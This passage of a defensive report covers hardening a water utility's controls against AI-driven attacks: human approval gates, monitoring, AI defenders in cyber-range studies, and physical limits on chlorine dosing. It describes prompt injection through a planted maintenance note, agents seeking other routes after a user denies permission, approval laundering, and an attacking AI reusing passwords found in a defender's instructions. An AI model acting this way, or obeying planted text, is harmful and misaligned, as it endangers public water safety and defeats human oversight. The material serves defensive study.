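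The utility also has to watch for access it didn't knowingly grant. Under the December 2025 principles, operators should make suppliers disclose AI features in their contracts, ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier, and keep control over switching AI features on and off. Without such terms, a routine software update could in effect add an AI feature to the access matrix without the utility's knowledge.

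*SoK*, the August 2026 review by Thapa and colleagues, calls this general approach "bounded deployment", which means limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the consequences of a mistake can spread. The system gets narrow permissions and uses other software only through an intermediary. Staff can undo its actions, and some actions need a person's approval first.

Thapa and colleagues screened 250 sources, kept 226 and sorted their evidence under fifty questions. Of these, 157 dealt with the new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders, but only 40 dealt with who keeps control when an AI works inside critical infrastructure. The team calls the review a synthesis, not a statistical analysis. Bounded deployment is a well-argued design, but the review doesn't measure how many failures it would prevent.

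### The confused deputy

A tool with its own account and narrow permissions can still do harm if someone gets it to misuse them. The programmer Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. It had permission to write to the directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save its output and gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

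The compiler stayed within its permissions. Its fault was using its own authority to carry out another person's request without checking whether that person had the same authority.

Prompt injection can turn a language model into a confused deputy. Suppose Alder Valley's tool can change pump start times, and a contractor plants a sentence in a maintenance note telling the tool to delay every pump. The tool has a valid credential and permission to change start times, so every control described so far would let the command through.

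One remedy is to allow an action only if both the tool and the person using it have permission to take it. A billing clerk could then no longer reach the pumps through the tool. But this would not stop the planted note from working if an engineer asked for the summary, because she is allowed to change the start times. The utility could therefore divide the tool in two. One part would read the notes and write summaries for people, with no power to act. The other would propose start times from pump numbers, flow rates and vibration readings, and would never receive free text.

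Someone could still falsify the readings, and the model could be wrong, so the part that acts needs limits on what it may write. Alder Valley could put a small conventional program between the tool and the SCADA server. The program would accept only changes to start times and reject any of more than 30 minutes.

The conventional program should also cap the number of pump stations that the tool can change in a day, because changes that are each within the limits can still cause harm together. If the tool delayed all nine stations by 30 minutes on the same morning, for example, the town's storage tanks might drain just as people got up. The program should also restore the fixed schedule if the tool fails or a tank runs low. CISA asks for a similar fallback to ordinary automation or manual control in any process that uses AI. The limits should be in the conventional program rather than the model's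 instructions, because planted text can override those instructions but can't change a program that the model has no permission to edit.

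## Human authorisation of dangerous actions

Even with narrow permissions, some accounts at Alder Valley must be able to send commands that could make people ill. The utility can require human authorisation for these commands. How much protection this gives depends mainly on what the equipment does when nobody has approved the command.

### Approval by rule and approval by machinery

Help Net Security reported that the human sign-off in Booz Allen's laboratory was only a rule of the test. Many commercial AI agents also have little more than a rule. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews five of them and finds that they largely lack deterministic enforcement, a fixed mechanism that always blocks an action unless set conditions are met. They rely on users to answer prompts, and often the only alternative is a second language model that reviews the actions.

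Alder Valley's procedures could require two people to agree before anyone raises the chlorine target above a certain level. That rule would restrain a careless colleague but not an attacker who has stolen the operator's account, because the PLC would execute the command whether or not anyone had agreed to it. If the equipment itself rejects the command until it receives proof of approval, the attacker has to break the mechanism or deceive the approver.

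### Four ways to enforce it

Turning the key switch on the front of a PLC allows program changes for a period of time, without approving any particular program. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other US agencies, describes a US site where intruders loaded a program that kept the logic other equipment relied on but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Turning the key back to "run", which blocks changes, would have locked that program in, so the agencies want staff to check the loaded program before turning the key.

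Staff can also leave the switch in the wrong position. In 2017, attackers installed the Triton (or HatMan) malware on safety controllers at a plant in the Middle East where the switch had been left in the "program" position during normal operation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners of these controllers to lock the key away and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in that position. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a controller already infected with the malware accepted the attackers' commands whatever the position of the key. The switch evidently worked through the controller's own software, which the attackers had changed. Alder Valley should ask its supplier whether its switches physically disconnect something or only send a signal to the software. On most PLCs, the key also doesn't prevent changes to the chlorine target, which operators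 adjust while the program is running.

**Two-person control** requires two people to act before a dangerous action can go ahead. The historical model is the release of nuclear weapons. In an American Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to work both. A crew in a second centre normally has to do the same. This prevents one rogue or deceived officer from launching a missile. The officers check only that the order is genuine, so they don't provide a second opinion on it, and a US president can give it alone. Alder Valley's two approvers have to judge the change itself, because if they checked only that a request came from the manager, a thief with the manager's account would get past both. The utility also has to prevent any single administrator from creating both approvers' accounts.

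A dangerous command can require a signature from a small device that the approver carries, which has its own screen, button and secret key. The device displays the proposed change and, when the approver presses the button, signs exactly what it displayed. A gateway in front of the programmable logic controller (PLC) checks the signature and lets through only that change. This matters because the action a user approves can differ from the one the system executes, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls "approval laundering". If malicious software on an operator's computer shows a target of 1.2 while requesting 12, the device's screen shows 12.

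In a **call-back**, the person who receives a request phones the requester on a number from the utility's own list, never on one supplied with the request. Security specialists call this out-of-band confirmation. It costs little, but the telephone is a separate channel only if the attacker doesn't control it, and many offices run their telephones over the same network as their computers. Staff can also skip the call unless the equipment waits for its result. Alder Valley could enforce the call-back by making the operator enter a code that the other person reads out from their device during the call.

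### One request to change the chlorine

Suppose Alder Valley normally aims for 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre, and operators may set the target anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 on their own. (All figures are illustrative.) One night, heavy rain washes soil into the river, and the dirtier water uses up chlorine faster. The operator wants to raise the target to 1.6 for a few hours. She enters the request at a control-room console and signs it with her own key, and the request goes to the duty engineer, who is at home.

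The engineer should not have to rely on the SCADA display, because whoever sent a false request may also have falsified the reading that seems to justify it. His device therefore shows the chlorine level from a second analyser, which sends its readings over a separate one-way link. It also describes the change in plain words. What he signs is more exact:

| Part of the signed request | Content | Purpose |
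|---|---|---|
| Device | The dosing PLC | Nobody can use the approval on another controller |
| Change | Target from 1.0 to 1.6 | The request fails if someone has altered the target in the meantime |
| Start | Within 15 minutes | An attacker can't save the approval for later |
| End | Back to 1.0 after six hours | A forgotten change expires |
| Serial number | Valid once | Nobody can send the same approval again |

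If the engineer doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the request lapses and the old target stays in place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general text on building AI agents, likewise advises that a software agent should pause if it gets no answer.

At a waterworks, however, keeping the old setting can also be dangerous if it leaves the water with too little chlorine. If the engineer is asleep, the system calls the next person on the rota. If nobody answers, the operator can walk to the dosing pump and adjust it by hand, which sets off an alarm and leaves a record. A remote attacker can't adjust the pump by hand, but might persuade the operator to do it. The operator can also stop the pump at its hand switch without asking anyone, because a delay in stopping an overdose could do more harm than a mistaken stop.

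### What a second approver adds

Suppose an approver passes 2% of malicious requests and an attacker sends fifty. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If two people must approve each request and their mistakes are independent, a malicious request gets past both with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The attacker's chance over fifty requests falls to 2%.

Two approvers at the same utility are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose that half of each approver's mistakes come from a false reading on a shared display, so that 1% of malicious requests deceive both at once. The attacker's chance of getting at least one of fifty requests approved is then 40%. If all the mistakes come from the display, the chance is 64%, the same as with one approver.

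Even 64% may be too low, because an attacker who controls the display doesn't have to wait for a mistake. If the screen shows a third of the real chlorine level, a careful person would approve a higher target nearly every time, and so would a careful colleague. The intruders that the FBI describes altered data on operators' displays and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so that systems could become unsafe without warning. A second approver is much more useful if he uses a different sensor or asks someone at the plant to test a water sample.

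The calculation also assumes that the attacker can keep trying after a refusal. If the first refusal freezes the requesting account until someone has spoken to its owner, an attacker with one account gets one try, and even a single approver lets him through only 2% of the time. Freezing accounts may suit a small utility better than putting a second engineer on every shift, although it will sometimes inconvenience an honest operator.

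The freeze should also apply to the account's other powers over the same equipment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that AI agents look for another way to complete a task when a user denies them permission. An agent that can't raise the chlorine target might try to change the program instead.

### Habit and misplaced trust

People who see the same prompt many times stop reading it. Most of the recent evidence comes from people supervising AI agents on ordinary computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Practitioners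 in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

Agents can ask users for approval less often, but fewer prompts do not guarantee better answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent showed 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a closed-off part of the computer. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do alone and what it had to ask about. This group saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the agent's task than the other groups did, yet approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133.

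Alder Valley's duty engineer sees far fewer requests than a programmer with hundreds of prompts. If operators change the chlorine target ten times a week and one change in fifty needs approval, he gets about ten requests a year. He probably won't approve them out of habit, but he may never have seen a malicious one. The utility could occasionally send him a harmful test request, which the gateway is set to reject whatever he answers, and count how often he and his colleagues approve. These tests would keep them alert and, after a few years, give a rough measurement to replace the assumed 2%.

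The wording of the request also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* reports that most approval prompts in commercial coding tools are raw commands on a single line, the least informative form. "Raise chlorine from 1.0 to 1.6 for six hours" is much easier to judge than a register number and a value.

Automation bias is a related failure, in which people rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong. Thapa and colleagues argue that an operator may keep formal authority over an AI system but lose effective control of it, because its recommendations are opaque, quick and persuasive. Their review does not measure how often this happens. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. They also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant by hand. If Alder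 Valley's software recommends a chlorine target, the approver could write down his own figure before seeing the software's. A large difference would prompt a discussion, whereas an approver who sees the recommendation first may just find reasons to agree with it.

### Impostors and persuasive machines

A familiar face or voice is no longer good evidence of identity. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with people who looked and sounded like senior colleagues. Hong Kong police said the others on the call were fakes. An attacker could use the same method to pose as the duty engineer and tell Alder Valley's night operator that he has approved the change but his device is broken.

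The defence is an approval process that doesn't rely on voices. The gateway accepts only a signature from a registered device, so the impostor would have to obtain a device or persuade the real engineer to press the button. He might also ask the utility to register a replacement, so staff should do that only in person, with a second employee present. If a device really is broken, the request goes to the next person on the rota.

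A persuader may not need a false identity. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and other universities compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. In the first experiment, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. In the fourth, participants could give away some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

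These results are only indirect evidence about a control room. The participants were online volunteers exchanging text with strangers, and little depended on their answers, whereas an engineer has a duty to refuse a dangerous change and can check an instrument. The study also didn't test speech, and an attacker would probably telephone. When the team contacted participants from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline offers little protection here, because an approver has to stay persuaded only until he authorises the action.

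A defender can make more use of the likely reason for the AI's advantage, which is that it wrote more, and faster, than the human debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also very poor at noticing which claims were false.

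Alder Valley can therefore restrict what a requester may send. Its request form should have fields for numbers and a short list of reasons, but no free-text box. An engineer who wants an explanation should ring the plant himself. He could still be persuaded, since the restricted AI in the study still matched the best-trained humans, but an attacker would have very little room to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues note that authentication may keep a persuasive AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade.

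### Pressure of time and machine speed

Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped their review when they were in a hurry. An attacker can create that hurry, for example with a false low-chlorine alarm at three in the morning. The best defence is to make waiting safe, so that nobody has to choose between a quick approval and a public health emergency. The request form should also have no "urgent" option that skips the approver. For the most dangerous changes, the gateway could hold an approved command for ten minutes so that anyone on duty can cancel it.

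It is disputed whether human approval can remain a real control when attackers work at machine speed. Thapa and colleagues describe a "speed-oversight gap", in which AI systems act faster than people can monitor, check and approve what they do. The Booz Allen model that reached the control zone in 16 minutes would have left a human defender little time to intervene.

An attacker's speed matters much less when equipment can't change a setting without a person's approval. A supervisor who has to notice a harmful action and stop it will often be too slow against a faster attacker, but an approver can take their time because the old setting stays in place until they act. An AI that reached Alder Valley's dosing gateway in 16 minutes would still have to wait for the engineer's approval.

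Sceptics have three good arguments against requiring human approval. First, some processes can't wait for a person. Equipment that protects a power line from a fault has to act within a fraction of a second, so people can only approve its limits in advance. Second, approvers may not understand what they are approving. A chlorine target is one number, but a new PLC program may run to thousands of lines, possibly written by another AI, and a person's approval adds little to the tests already run on it. Third, every delay gives managers a reason to exempt more actions from approval, and after a few years of sensible exceptions, few actions may still require it.

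Human approval is therefore an effective control when the equipment enforces it, waiting is safe and the approver has independent evidence they can understand. It does not stop an attacker who can steal records or disable servers without taking an action that requires approval. Those attacks may call for automatic containment, which the next section covers.

### Rare actions and routine ones

A utility that demanded approval for everything would soon recreate the programmers' problem of endless prompts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions in advance. It blocks everything on a forbidden list, lets low-risk actions through and sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on whether staff can undo an action and how much damage a mistake would do. Categories that are too broad block harmless work, and very fine ones are a burden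 to maintain. Alder Valley could manage with a short list:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Set the chlorine target between 0.8 and 1.2 | Yes | The operator alone |
| Set it outside that range, but between 0.5 and 2.0, for up to six hours | The setting, but not the water already sent out | The operator and the duty engineer |
| Load a new program into the dosing PLC | Yes, from a checked backup, but not its effects | Two engineers, one of them at the cabinet with the key |
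| Set the target below 0.5 or above 2.0 | The setting, but not the water already sent out | Nobody can approve it, and the gateway rejects it |

Even the gateway's outer limits are only software. A later section covers physical limits that no approval can override.

The operator's own limit in the table is a range of values rather than a step size. If she could make any change of up to 0.2 without approval, an attacker with her account could raise the value from 1.0 to 2.0 in five permitted changes.

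Separate permitted actions can also combine to cause harm. If someone recalibrates the analyser so that it reads half the true level, the PLC will add far too much chlorine while the target stays at an ordinary 1.0. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* argues more generally that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Alder Valley should therefore require a second person to approve recalibration of the analyser, even though it is routine maintenance, and to compare the result with a hand test of the water.

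## Monitoring, and responding in time

To stop an attacker who never needs anyone's approval, a utility has to notice the intrusion and contain it before it does harm. Monitoring can also reveal that another safeguard has failed, for example because somebody changed a firewall rule by mistake.

### What a plant can observe

A network flow is a record of which two machines exchanged messages, when, and how much data they sent. Alder Valley's switches can copy their traffic to a monitoring computer, which builds these records without sending anything to the controllers. A flow from an office laptop to the dosing PLC would be suspicious whatever the messages contained. Login records add the account, the machine and the time, so they would show if the vendor's account opened a session at three in the morning with no booking.

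The utility can also regularly read the program from each PLC and compare it with an approved copy. It should do this from a separate machine, because Stuxnet hid its changes from engineers who viewed the program through an infected workstation.

Physical readings are harder to falsify, because they have to agree with one another. Suppose Alder Valley treats 20 million litres a day and adds 1 milligram of chlorine to each litre, so it uses 20 kg of chlorine a day, or about 0.8 kg an hour. If an attacker raised the dose tenfold and froze the analyser's reading, the operator's screen would look normal, but the tank would lose more than 8 kg an hour. Scales under the tank would show this well within the hour. To hide it, the attacker would have to falsify the weight too, and keep it consistent with the pump speed and the water flow. If the scales have their own dial and no network connection,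 nobody can falsify their reading remotely.

Intruders often stay in the area between office and plant networks for months or years before anyone detects them, according to Booz Allen's *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*.

### Regular traffic and decoys

Control networks are easier to monitor than office networks because their traffic is more repetitive. Alder Valley's SCADA server requests the same readings from each PLC every few seconds, and the network carries little other traffic. The utility can list the normal exchanges and raise an alarm at anything else. By contrast, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, recorded alerts on a simulated office network even when nobody was using or attacking it. Most came from Windows' own processes and the mail server.

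Attackers can also use the regularity of this traffic. Help Net Security reported that a model in Booz Allen's laboratory singled out a protective relay that was sending the same unanswered request every second, and worked out how to pose as the device that should have answered. A defender who noticed the same pattern could have set an alarm for any reply.

A more serious weakness is that an attacker who controls a SCADA server can send a harmful chlorine target that differs from the list of normal exchanges only in its value. The first sign of the attack may be a change in the physical readings.

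Decoys catch some attackers earlier. A decoy system, often called a honeypot, looks like a real server or PLC but does no work. A decoy credential is a login that nobody should use, left where an intruder would look. Alder Valley could put one in the shared folder where the agent in the earlier example found an engineer's password. The login would open nothing, but any attempt to use it would set off an alarm. Employees have no reason to touch a decoy, so even one attempt is strong evidence of an intruder.

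Decoys probably work well against AI attackers. The attacking model in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* relied mostly on passwords, so it would probably have tried a planted password. The study lists decoy services among the defender's options but reports no results for them. A careful attacker might recognise a decoy or go straight to the real server.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one event in a million on a network is hostile, and that a detector catches 99% of hostile events and misfires on 0.1% of harmless ones. This sounds like an excellent detector. In a million events, however, it raises 0.99 true alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones. If p is the share of events that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a given alarm is real is

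dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

which here comes to 0.1%. On a network with a million events a day, staff would get an alarm about every 86 seconds, nearly all of them false. They would soon stop reading them.

A second signal greatly reduces false alarms if it is independent of the first. Suppose a second detector is as good as the first, and staff act only when both fire. The pair catches 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, of hostile events. Both misfire on the same harmless event with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Staff therefore get about one false alarm for each true one, and detection falls by only one percentage point.

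Two detectors are as hard to make independent as two approvers. If a tenth of the first detector's false alarms come from maintenance work that also sets off the second, the pair produces about a hundred false alarms for each true one. Alder Valley should choose signals with different causes. A new PLC program is better paired with the absence of an open maintenance job than with an unusual network flow to the same PLC, because every legitimate update produces both a new program and an unusual flow.

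Regular traffic and decoys reduce the same problem by lowering the false-alarm rate. If the single detector misfired on one in 100,000 events instead of one in 1,000, it would produce ten false alarms for each true one.

Real false-alarm rates can be much higher than 0.1%. Nyberg and colleagues checked their network every 30 seconds. For each attack step they monitored, the average chance of a false alert was 1.7% per check, and 3.3% when simulated staff were at work. At 3.3%, each monitored step would produce about eight false alerts in two hours.

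### The timing condition

Even a correct alarm can come too late. For a defence that relies on response to work,

time to detect + time to decide + time to contain < time to the harmful effect

with both sides measured from the moment the attack begins. The condition gives very different answers for the two attacks described earlier, the 16-minute run in Booz Allen's laboratory and GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, where nobody was responding.

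| Measured response | Time taken | Against 16 minutes | Against 15.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security team, from first alert to approval | 45 minutes | At least 29 minutes late | More than 14 hours left to detect and contain |
| An AI defender, from the attack's start to containment | 48 minutes | 32 minutes late | More than 14 hours to spare |

The first response time comes from Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, which describes research for one of the company's own products. This time excludes the period before the alert and the time taken to carry out the decision. The company's simulated AI attacker took over the whole Windows network in six minutes. The second response time comes from one run in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

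The 16 minutes may overstate how long defenders would have to respond. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the models had to wait for human approval before exploiting a flaw and before moving equipment, so an attacker who skipped those pauses could be faster.

The 16 minutes, however, cover only the time until the model began acting in the control zone, and harm can come later. If treated water spends two hours in a tank at Alder Valley before it reaches the first home, an overdose takes at least 136 minutes to reach anyone, and a 48-minute response would be fast enough. Staff would still have to stop the water in the tank from leaving the plant. There is no such delay if an attacker stops the pumps or opens a circuit breaker.

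The 15-hour attack gives defenders plenty of time to respond only if somebody is watching. If it starts at six on a Friday evening and nobody reads the alerts until eight on Monday morning, the attacker finishes more than 46 hours before the response begins. A small utility may gain more from paying someone to answer alarms at weekends than from buying a better detector.

Utilities can measure their own response times. According to MeriTalk, Mischa Beckett of the technology contractor GDIT recommends hour-long exercises in which staff talk through an attack, and calls them a cheap and very valuable first step. Such an exercise can show how long a decision takes and who has to make it. A test alarm at three in the morning would also show whether anyone answers.

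### AI defenders against an AI attacker

The obvious way to counter a faster attacker is to speed up the defence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had AI agents defend networks while Claude Opus 4.6 attacked. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, the small model that had done badly as an attacker. The defender could add firewall rules, stop programs, change passwords and disconnect machines from the network.

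The first tests ran in 60-minute sessions on two simulated networks, one with six machines and one with 30. The attacker tried to capture one piece of hidden data from each machine.

| Where the defender worked | Captured, 6 machines | Captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 | 20 |
| One agent on a single important machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent with administrator access to every machine | 0 | 0 |

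The two defending models did equally well, except in one arrangement, where their results differed by one capture. Guarding a single machine achieved little because the attacker went around it. On the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through an identical flaw in the other. A single agent with access to everything did as well as 30 separate agents and cost between $1 and $3 on the larger network.

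The zeros look less impressive given how the defenders achieved them. On the larger network, they set the machines' firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. The study measured how much the attacker captured, but not whether the network's ordinary users could still work. At a water utility, a defence like this could cut the SCADA server off from the pumps.

The team then moved to the two professional ranges described earlier. The defender got a 30-minute head start, full documentation, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools.

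| Range | Defender | Length of attack | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | About 48 h, over several sessions | 16, including some outside the original 15 |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

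On the two-organisation range, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in. On the company range, the same defender changed every password in the central directory but left the default passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools and found one of the new passwords in the defender's logged commands. The attacker still won, but it took three times as long as it did without a defender.

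Alias2-mini detected the attacker on the company range after about 20 minutes, whereas Opus 4.6 took two hours. But Alias2-mini then changed none of the important passwords. In the fourth hour, it switched off password logins on its own machine without first installing a key, permanently locking itself out. The lockout probably didn't decide the outcome, because the attacker had already copied the central directory's passwords after an hour and 44 minutes.

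According to the study's summary, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. The upper figure matches the result on the company range, where the attacker took six machines with Opus 4.6 defending and eleven with no defender. The summary omits worse results from the same study. Defending agents on a single machine still let the attacker capture 60 to 70% of the hidden data, and the attacker took 85% of the machines on the company range when alias2-mini defended it.

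The zeros on the two-organisation range also need a fairer comparison, because the defended sessions were much shorter than the 48 hours the attacker had without a defender. In an undefended session of about four hours, the attacker took only three machines. The difference for alias2-mini is therefore three machines, and the range's strong passwords may account for much of it.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each combination of defender and professional range only once, and they say that such variable results need statistical testing. They also think they overestimated detection, because the attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy. The paper declares no competing interests, although its contributors work for Alias Robotics, which supplies the agents, and CYBER RANGES, which supplies the professional ranges. The study provides decent evidence that an AI defender can slow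 an AI attacker, but only weak evidence of how often this happens.

### When the response costs more than the attack

Nyberg and colleagues did measure the disruption that the defence caused. They ran 134 two-hour episodes on a network of 37 virtual machines, using a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency maintains. The attacker was an automated tool called Lore, which picks from a set of prepared actions. The defender could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The defender received penalty points for every machine the attacker controlled and for every machine the defender had disabled.

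The team compared a defender that did nothing, a fixed rule that reacted to every alert, and two agents trained in simulation, one of them with false alerts. Five people experienced in reading logs did the same task. The table gives average penalties with simulated staff at work; lower is better.

| Defender | Wide-ranging attacker | Attacker with one narrow route | Part of the narrow-route penalty due to the defence |
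|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
| Trained agent | 14,270 | 13,205 | 11,770 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 | 815 |

Against the narrow attacker, every automated defender that acted did worse than the one that did nothing. The first trained agent caused 11,770 points of disruption fighting an attack that would have caused 2,883 if ignored. People did far better than the automated defenders against the wide-ranging attacker, mainly because they were better at recognising false alerts. Training an agent with false alerts also helped, because it then acted less often.

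These scores depend on the points the team gave to each kind of damage, and the more aggressive agents would do better on a network where secrecy mattered more than availability. Only five people took part, the network was an office network, and the trained agents were not language models. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their approach is still far from practical for a real organisation because it is so sensitive to false alerts.

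Plants have even more reason to value availability. At the event MeriTalk covered, Walid Dimachkie of the security vendor Appgate said that operators can't let automatic fixes run by themselves, because a fix might interrupt a base's supply of clean water. An attacker could also exploit the automation. If a certain alarm makes Alder Valley disconnect its SCADA server, an attacker who can't reach the pumps might set off that alarm on purpose.

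### Responses that a plant can automate

Waiting for a person to act is also dangerous when an attack takes 16 minutes, and governments are moving towards automation. Computer Weekly reported that in May 2026 the director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ described a blueprint for a national system that would build AI agents into "machine-speed cyber defence".

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because responses differ in how much they interrupt. A utility can reasonably automate a response if the plant runs normally without what the response removes and staff can reverse it within minutes.

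| Response at Alder Valley | Cost if the alarm is false | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Save the logs and ring the duty engineer | A disturbed night | Automatic |
| End a vendor's session and close remote access | A late repair | Automatic |
| Reject new PLC programs sent over the network | A delayed update | Automatic |
| Cut off one office laptop | One person can't work | Automatic if two signals agree |
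| Disconnect the control room from the intermediate zone | The office loses its plant readings | Automatic only if staff have practised running this way |
| Disconnect the SCADA server from the PLCs | Operators lose their view of ten sites | A person |
| Stop the pumps or the chlorine | Low pressure or untreated water | A person, apart from built-in safety limits |

(A later section deals with disconnecting the plant in stages.)

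Closing remote access takes seconds, so it removes most of the deciding and containing time from the timing condition. If the monitoring computer detects a strange vendor session in its tenth minute, the automatic response can end the session before the sixteenth. Closing remote access won't stop a harmful program that the attacker has already left in the control room. Rejecting new PLC programs could also prevent an engineer from restoring a good one, so the engineer should be able to override the rejection at the cabinet, with the key.

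Whatever carries out these responses will be an attractive target. In one early run of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker found administrators' passwords for every machine in the defender's instructions and used them to get past the defences. Alder Valley's automatic responder should have permission to take only the actions on its list, and no way to command a PLC. If a language model chooses the response, it needs a limiting program like the pump-failure tool's, with a cap on how many machines the model can cut off in an hour.

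The responder also has to check that each action worked and had no side effects. On Nyberg and colleagues' network, some commands to disable a machine never ran, and simulated staff switched machines back on until the team prevented this. The first version of the blocking command also stopped the blocked machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what the attacker was doing there.

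## Physical limits and independent safety systems

If all of these defences fail, the attacker controls Alder Valley's SCADA software and can send any command to the dosing PLC or replace its program. How much harm the attacker can do then depends on the equipment around the PLC and whether a network message can change that equipment.

| Layer | Example at Alder Valley | Can a network message change it? |
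|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | A relief valve, a mechanical stop, a small dosing pump or tank | No |
| Hard-wired interlock | A flow switch in the dosing pump's power supply | No, unless its sensor takes settings over the network |
| Local switch | A hand-off-auto switch beside the pump | No, if it breaks the motor's circuit; yes, if it only sends a signal to the PLC |
| Safety instrumented system | A separate controller that shuts the outlet when the chlorine level is wrong | Often yes, from the computer that programs it |

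### Valves, stops and sizes

A relief valve has a spring that holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. One on Alder Valley's mains could protect a pipe if an attacker ran too many pumps at once. A mechanical stop is a bolt or collar that keeps a part from moving too far, such as a valve that must never open more than a third of the way. Neither device has any electronics, so an attacker cannot send it commands. Both can corrode or stick, and a fitter can set them wrongly, so staff have to test them.

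The size of the equipment also limits the harm an attacker can do. A pump can't exceed its capacity, and a tank can't supply more than it holds. Water engineers relied on this to prevent accidents long before they worried about hackers. In May 1992, too much fluoride got into the water at Hooper Bay, Alaska. An estimated 296 people fell ill and one died, according to the Indian Health Service.

*Engineering and Administrative Recommendations for Water Fluoridation, 1995*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warns that an oversized fluoride pump can cause a serious overdose if set too high. It recommends running pumps at 30 to 70% of capacity. For plants that use fluoride in acid form, it also recommends having a large store feed a small "day tank", which usually holds one or two days' supply.

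### A smaller pump and a day tank

Alder Valley could apply the same rules to chlorine. The plant treats 20 million litres a day, or about 833,000 litres an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that its present pump can deliver 10 kg of chlorine an hour, 12 times the normal need, from a 600 kg tank, and that the PLC's program rejects any target above 2.0.

This software limit costs nothing and stops an honest mistake as well as a smaller pump would. But an attacker who replaces the program also removes the limit, and the old pump can then produce a chlorine concentration of 12 milligrams per litre. The US limit for drinking water is a yearly average of 4 milligrams per litre.

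| Equipment | Highest chlorine level at normal flow | Time until the tank is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg/hour pump, 600 kg tank | 12 mg per litre | 60 hours |
| 10 kg/hour pump, 30 kg day tank | 12 mg per litre | 3 hours |
| 2 kg/hour pump, 30 kg day tank | 2.4 mg per litre | 15 hours |

The day tank limits how long an overdose lasts but not its concentration, so changing the pump is more important. The tank still helps if chlorine gets past the pump, since liquid can siphon through a stopped pump into the water main. CDC requires two anti-siphon valves on fluoride lines for this reason. If the PLC can refill the tank from the main store, the attacker can too, and the tank no longer limits the overdose. For fluoride acid, the Arkansas Department of Health recommends a transfer pump that staff control by hand.

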